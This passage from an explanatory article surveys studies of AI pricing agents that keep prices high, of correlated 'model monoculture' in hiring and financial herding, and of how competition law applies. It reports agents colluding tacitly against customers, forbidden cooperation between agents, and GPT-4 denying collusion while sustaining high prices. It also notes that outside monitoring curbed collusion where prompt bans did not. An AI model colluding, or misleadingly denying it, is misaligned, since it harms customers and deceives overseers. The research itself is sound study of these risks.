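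The researchers compared two prompts in 21 markets each, one warning against actions that undermine profitability and the other pointing out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69 with the second prompt. They were substantially higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, copies with the first prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials, so they weren't missing that fact about demand.

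In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. So the result isn't specific to a model from 2023.

To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues rewound the markets and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The copy's next price rose by an average of about 0.04, roughly 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. This is direct evidence that concern about price wars raises prices, though modestly.

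The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. Each firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, but the estimates for the high-price prompt imply that if one firm cut its price by 0.10 and kept it there, the other would lower its price by only about 0.02. Two copies of a model that read the same price history might also move their prices together without either punishing the other. A large, sudden cut could provoke a stronger reaction than the small price changes in a settled market. Tacit collusion in the strict sense therefore remains possible, but the evidence that prices were high is much stronger than the evidence about why.

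Both firms still charged more than the competitive price when the two firms used different prompts. The firm with the high-price prompt charged more than its rival and earned less. Telling the models to prefer early profits to later ones didn't lower prices either, although impatience ought to weaken collusion. Prices again averaged 1.69, and the models mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before.

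### Sellers on the same model and on different ones

Lee used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek as the sellers in the four-seller market, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

Sellers set their opening prices before seeing anything the others did, so matching opening prices reflect a common cause. Every Gemini seller in every market opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. DeepSeek and GPT sellers' opening prices varied, averaging 2.74 for DeepSeek and 1.87 for GPT.

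The next table shows profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. All four sellers use the same model in the diagonal cells, and two sellers use each model in the other cells.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

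Copies of one model can end up at very different prices. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts. GPT had a low score even though its customers faced high prices. Its sellers drifted to an average price of 2.62, above even the monopoly price, and lost sales. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers' similarity hurt both customers and sellers, because prices froze at the opening 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

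*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports an equally wide spread in markets with two sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged more than the competitive price in over 98% of rounds, GPT-5 usually settled between the competitive and monopoly levels, and most open models ended up below the competitive level. Llama 3.1 8B sold below cost for most of its runs with one of the prompts.

Once Lee's markets had settled, sellers rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After period 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18% of the time. This looks more like inertia from a shared starting point than tacit collusion, although a model may also hold its price to avoid a price war that would not have happened.

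Mixing models made little difference on average. The mixed markets scored 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a gap that chance could easily produce. Combining Gemini with Claude gave the highest score. A market with one seller on each model scored only 0.02, but this may be due more to the presence of one unstable model, GPT, than to the number of different models, since the three pairings that include GPT average 0.07. Lee's estimates for individual combinations are uncertain, and most lose statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons.

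Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked at other differences between sellers. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They made some agents patient and others impatient by setting a long or short horizon for profits in the prompt. Some sellers competed against Q-learning, an older method that learns profitable prices by trial and error.

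| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Four patient copies | 11% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |

Differences in goals, data and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Lee found something similar in mixed markets, where DeepSeek sellers priced a few cents below Gemini sellers and earned more.

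Field evidence on language models is still lacking, but there is some on older pricing software. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in places with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that each rival's software must be able to respond to the other's price changes with its own, but it doesn't show that the rivals need the same software.

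Outside pricing, *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that forbidden cooperation between agents rose with the number of copies and was lower than expected in groups that mixed two models.

### When collusion requires different choices

Rivals can collude without charging the same price. They can divide a market, so that each has part of it to itself, or take turns winning contracts. Both schemes require them to choose differently from one another.

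Suppose two sellers can each serve either the north or the south of a city. If they choose different halves, each has a monopoly worth 1. If they choose the same half, competition leaves both with nothing. Copies of a model play this game badly because it rewards choosing differently, so customers are more likely to benefit from competition when both sellers are copies of the same model.

The protection disappears if the sellers' circumstances differ. Lin and colleagues (2024) had language models run two firms that each sold two products, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply. Firms that follow the same rule, such as "sell what you make more cheaply", can therefore make different choices. *Institutional AI* (2026) reuses this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini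 2.5 Flash. Lee reports that pairs of different models colluded about as much there as pairs of copies, which makes sense if the difference in costs was enough to determine each firm's choice.

### When matching hurts the firms themselves

In the hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, the firms' likeness benefits neither of them. Each firm's agent reads either CVs or letters and sees a score for every applicant,

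s = a + ε,

where a is 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, and ε is a random error with a standard normal distribution, independent between CVs and letters. Applicants are equally likely to prefer either firm.

If both agents read the CVs, both firms see the same scores and make offers to the same people. Together the firms have places for half the applicants, so they must make offers to everyone who scores in the upper half, which means a pass mark of 0.5. A highly productive applicant passes with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since the firms hire half of all applicants, and half of all applicants are highly productive, the share of recruits who are highly productive is also about 69%.

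If one agent reads letters, an applicant gets a job by passing either test. The pass mark c must then leave half of the applicants without any offer, so

½Φ(c − 1)² + ½Φ(c)² = ½.

This gives c ≈ 1.05, about twice as high as before. Highly productive applicants fail both tests with probability Φ(0.05)², or about 27%, so 73% of them get jobs and 73% of recruits are highly productive. With 1,000 applicants and 500 places, the firms hire about 364 highly productive people when they read different documents and 346 when they read the same ones. Reading the same documents therefore means that about 19 jobs go to weaker applicants instead of highly productive ones.

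No competition authority would call this collusion, because it leaves both firms worse off. Each firm would prefer to read a different document from the other, but their agents have no way to agree on which firm reads which document.

### Herding in financial markets

Investors' independent mistakes largely cancel out, but adding more investors hardly helps if their mistakes are correlated. Similarly, adding more copies of a model hardly helped the simulated prediction markets.

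In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could make investors act alike because they get the same signal from one underlying model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists similar concerns from the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the international body of securities regulators. Cecchetti and colleagues use the term "model uniformity" in a 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, and Kundu and colleagues apply it to agents that run on the same family of models.

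The best field evidence comes from moments when the technology failed. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 ChatGPT outages that fell within US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The study compares trading in each five-minute interval with trading in the same stock at the same time on the five previous days. During outages:

- small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%,
- signs of disagreement between investors increased,
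- the main factor common to all stocks explained 11% of the variation in returns, down from 17%,
- the market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5% and the part specific to single firms by 12.1%.

Prices also showed signs of overreaction when ChatGPT was working. After small investors sold, prices tended to fall over the next few minutes and recover within days, so the synchronised trading doesn't seem to have been based on better information.

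Outages are a good natural experiment because investors don't choose when they happen. But 21 outages are few for estimating market-wide effects, and a drop of about 6% in small investors' trading seems small to have cut market-wide volatility by more than a quarter. Less trading may also reduce volatility whether or not the remaining investors think alike. The study has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or how any one user traded. Ballestero and colleagues cite a second natural experiment, by Cao, Wang and Yang (2026), as evidence that access to generative AI produced algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency trading.

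Laboratory evidence seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran classic herding experiments with language models. The models followed the crowd less than people do and relied mostly on their private information, but they did herd when herding was profitable and the researchers guided them to maximise profit.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of herding. Hansen and Lee tested imitation, in which investors copy what they see others do. ChatGPT users who never see each other's trades may still sell the same stock because they got the same answer, and this can happen even if the agent ignores what other investors do.

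Neither finding is about AI agents trading for themselves in real markets. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) covers simulations in which similar prompts led to correlated trading and in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 agents until it produced bubbles. But none of the studies it reviews measures herding among agents in live markets.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when firms have an agreement. In the United States, firms can legally watch and follow each other's prices, even if customers pay more. Courts look for further evidence of an agreement, such as a promise or an exchange of confidential information. The law therefore covers explicit agreements well, but it covers tacit collusion poorly and hardly covers parallel conduct that has a common cause.

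Recent cases about pricing software are consistent with this. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on the information competing landlords shared through it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because buying the same product was not in itself an illegal restraint of trade. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to adopt an algorithm on the understanding that rivals will use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. Such an understanding could turn parallel purchases into an agreement.

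Language models make it harder to judge whether sellers intend to collude. A shopkeeper who asks a model whether it will collude may get a no that sounds sincere. Fish and colleagues got that answer from GPT-4, which kept prices high in their experiment. Customers could overpay even if every seller acted in good faith.

In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the Justice Department, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said that a company with a serious compliance programme has to understand how its pricing technology works, and that companies should ask whether their AI tools make it easier to coordinate with competitors. The remarks show what prosecutors expect of companies, but prosecutors still have to prove an agreement.

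Even if the law dropped this requirement, investigators would have to decide which seller to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced just below it. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would find one that had only followed Gemini's lead.

### Mixing models and adding randomness

The obvious remedy for monoculture is to use different models. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, recommends this for finance, along with stress tests and better validation. Using different models clearly helps when agents are trying to choose differently, and errors are less correlated between different models than between copies of the same model.

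But using a different supplier doesn't guarantee a different choice. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Firms that want their errors to be less correlated might therefore have to use a worse model, which few would do voluntarily. Mixing models can also make pricing worse for customers, as it did with Gemini and Claude.

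Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that regulators should care more about other kinds of variety, such as different types of algorithm, unequal access to data and a larger number of sellers. Of the rules that could encourage such variety, limits on data-sharing are the easiest to enforce. However, the experiment supports such limits only indirectly, because one seller had less data than the other, whereas a general rule would restrict both.

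An easier fix is to randomize. In the hiring example, if two agents each tossed a coin to decide which document to read, they would differ half the time, and about 71% of recruits would be highly productive. That recovers half of the loss without any contact between the firms. Raising the temperature is a cruder way to randomize, and it makes models worse at matching when matching is useful. It also does not prevent high prices. In Lee's experiment, GPT's sellers were the most erratic, and their customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

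Randomness in training can help too. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning methods, rerunning the training on the same data makes it much less likely that all the resulting models wrongly reject the same person. This doesn't hold for people from a group missing from the data. If one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 misses the group 37% of the time. Getting that risk below 1% takes a sample of about 4,600.

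Firms could also tell their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction. In *Institutional AI*, however, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that monitored the firms and enforced rules did.
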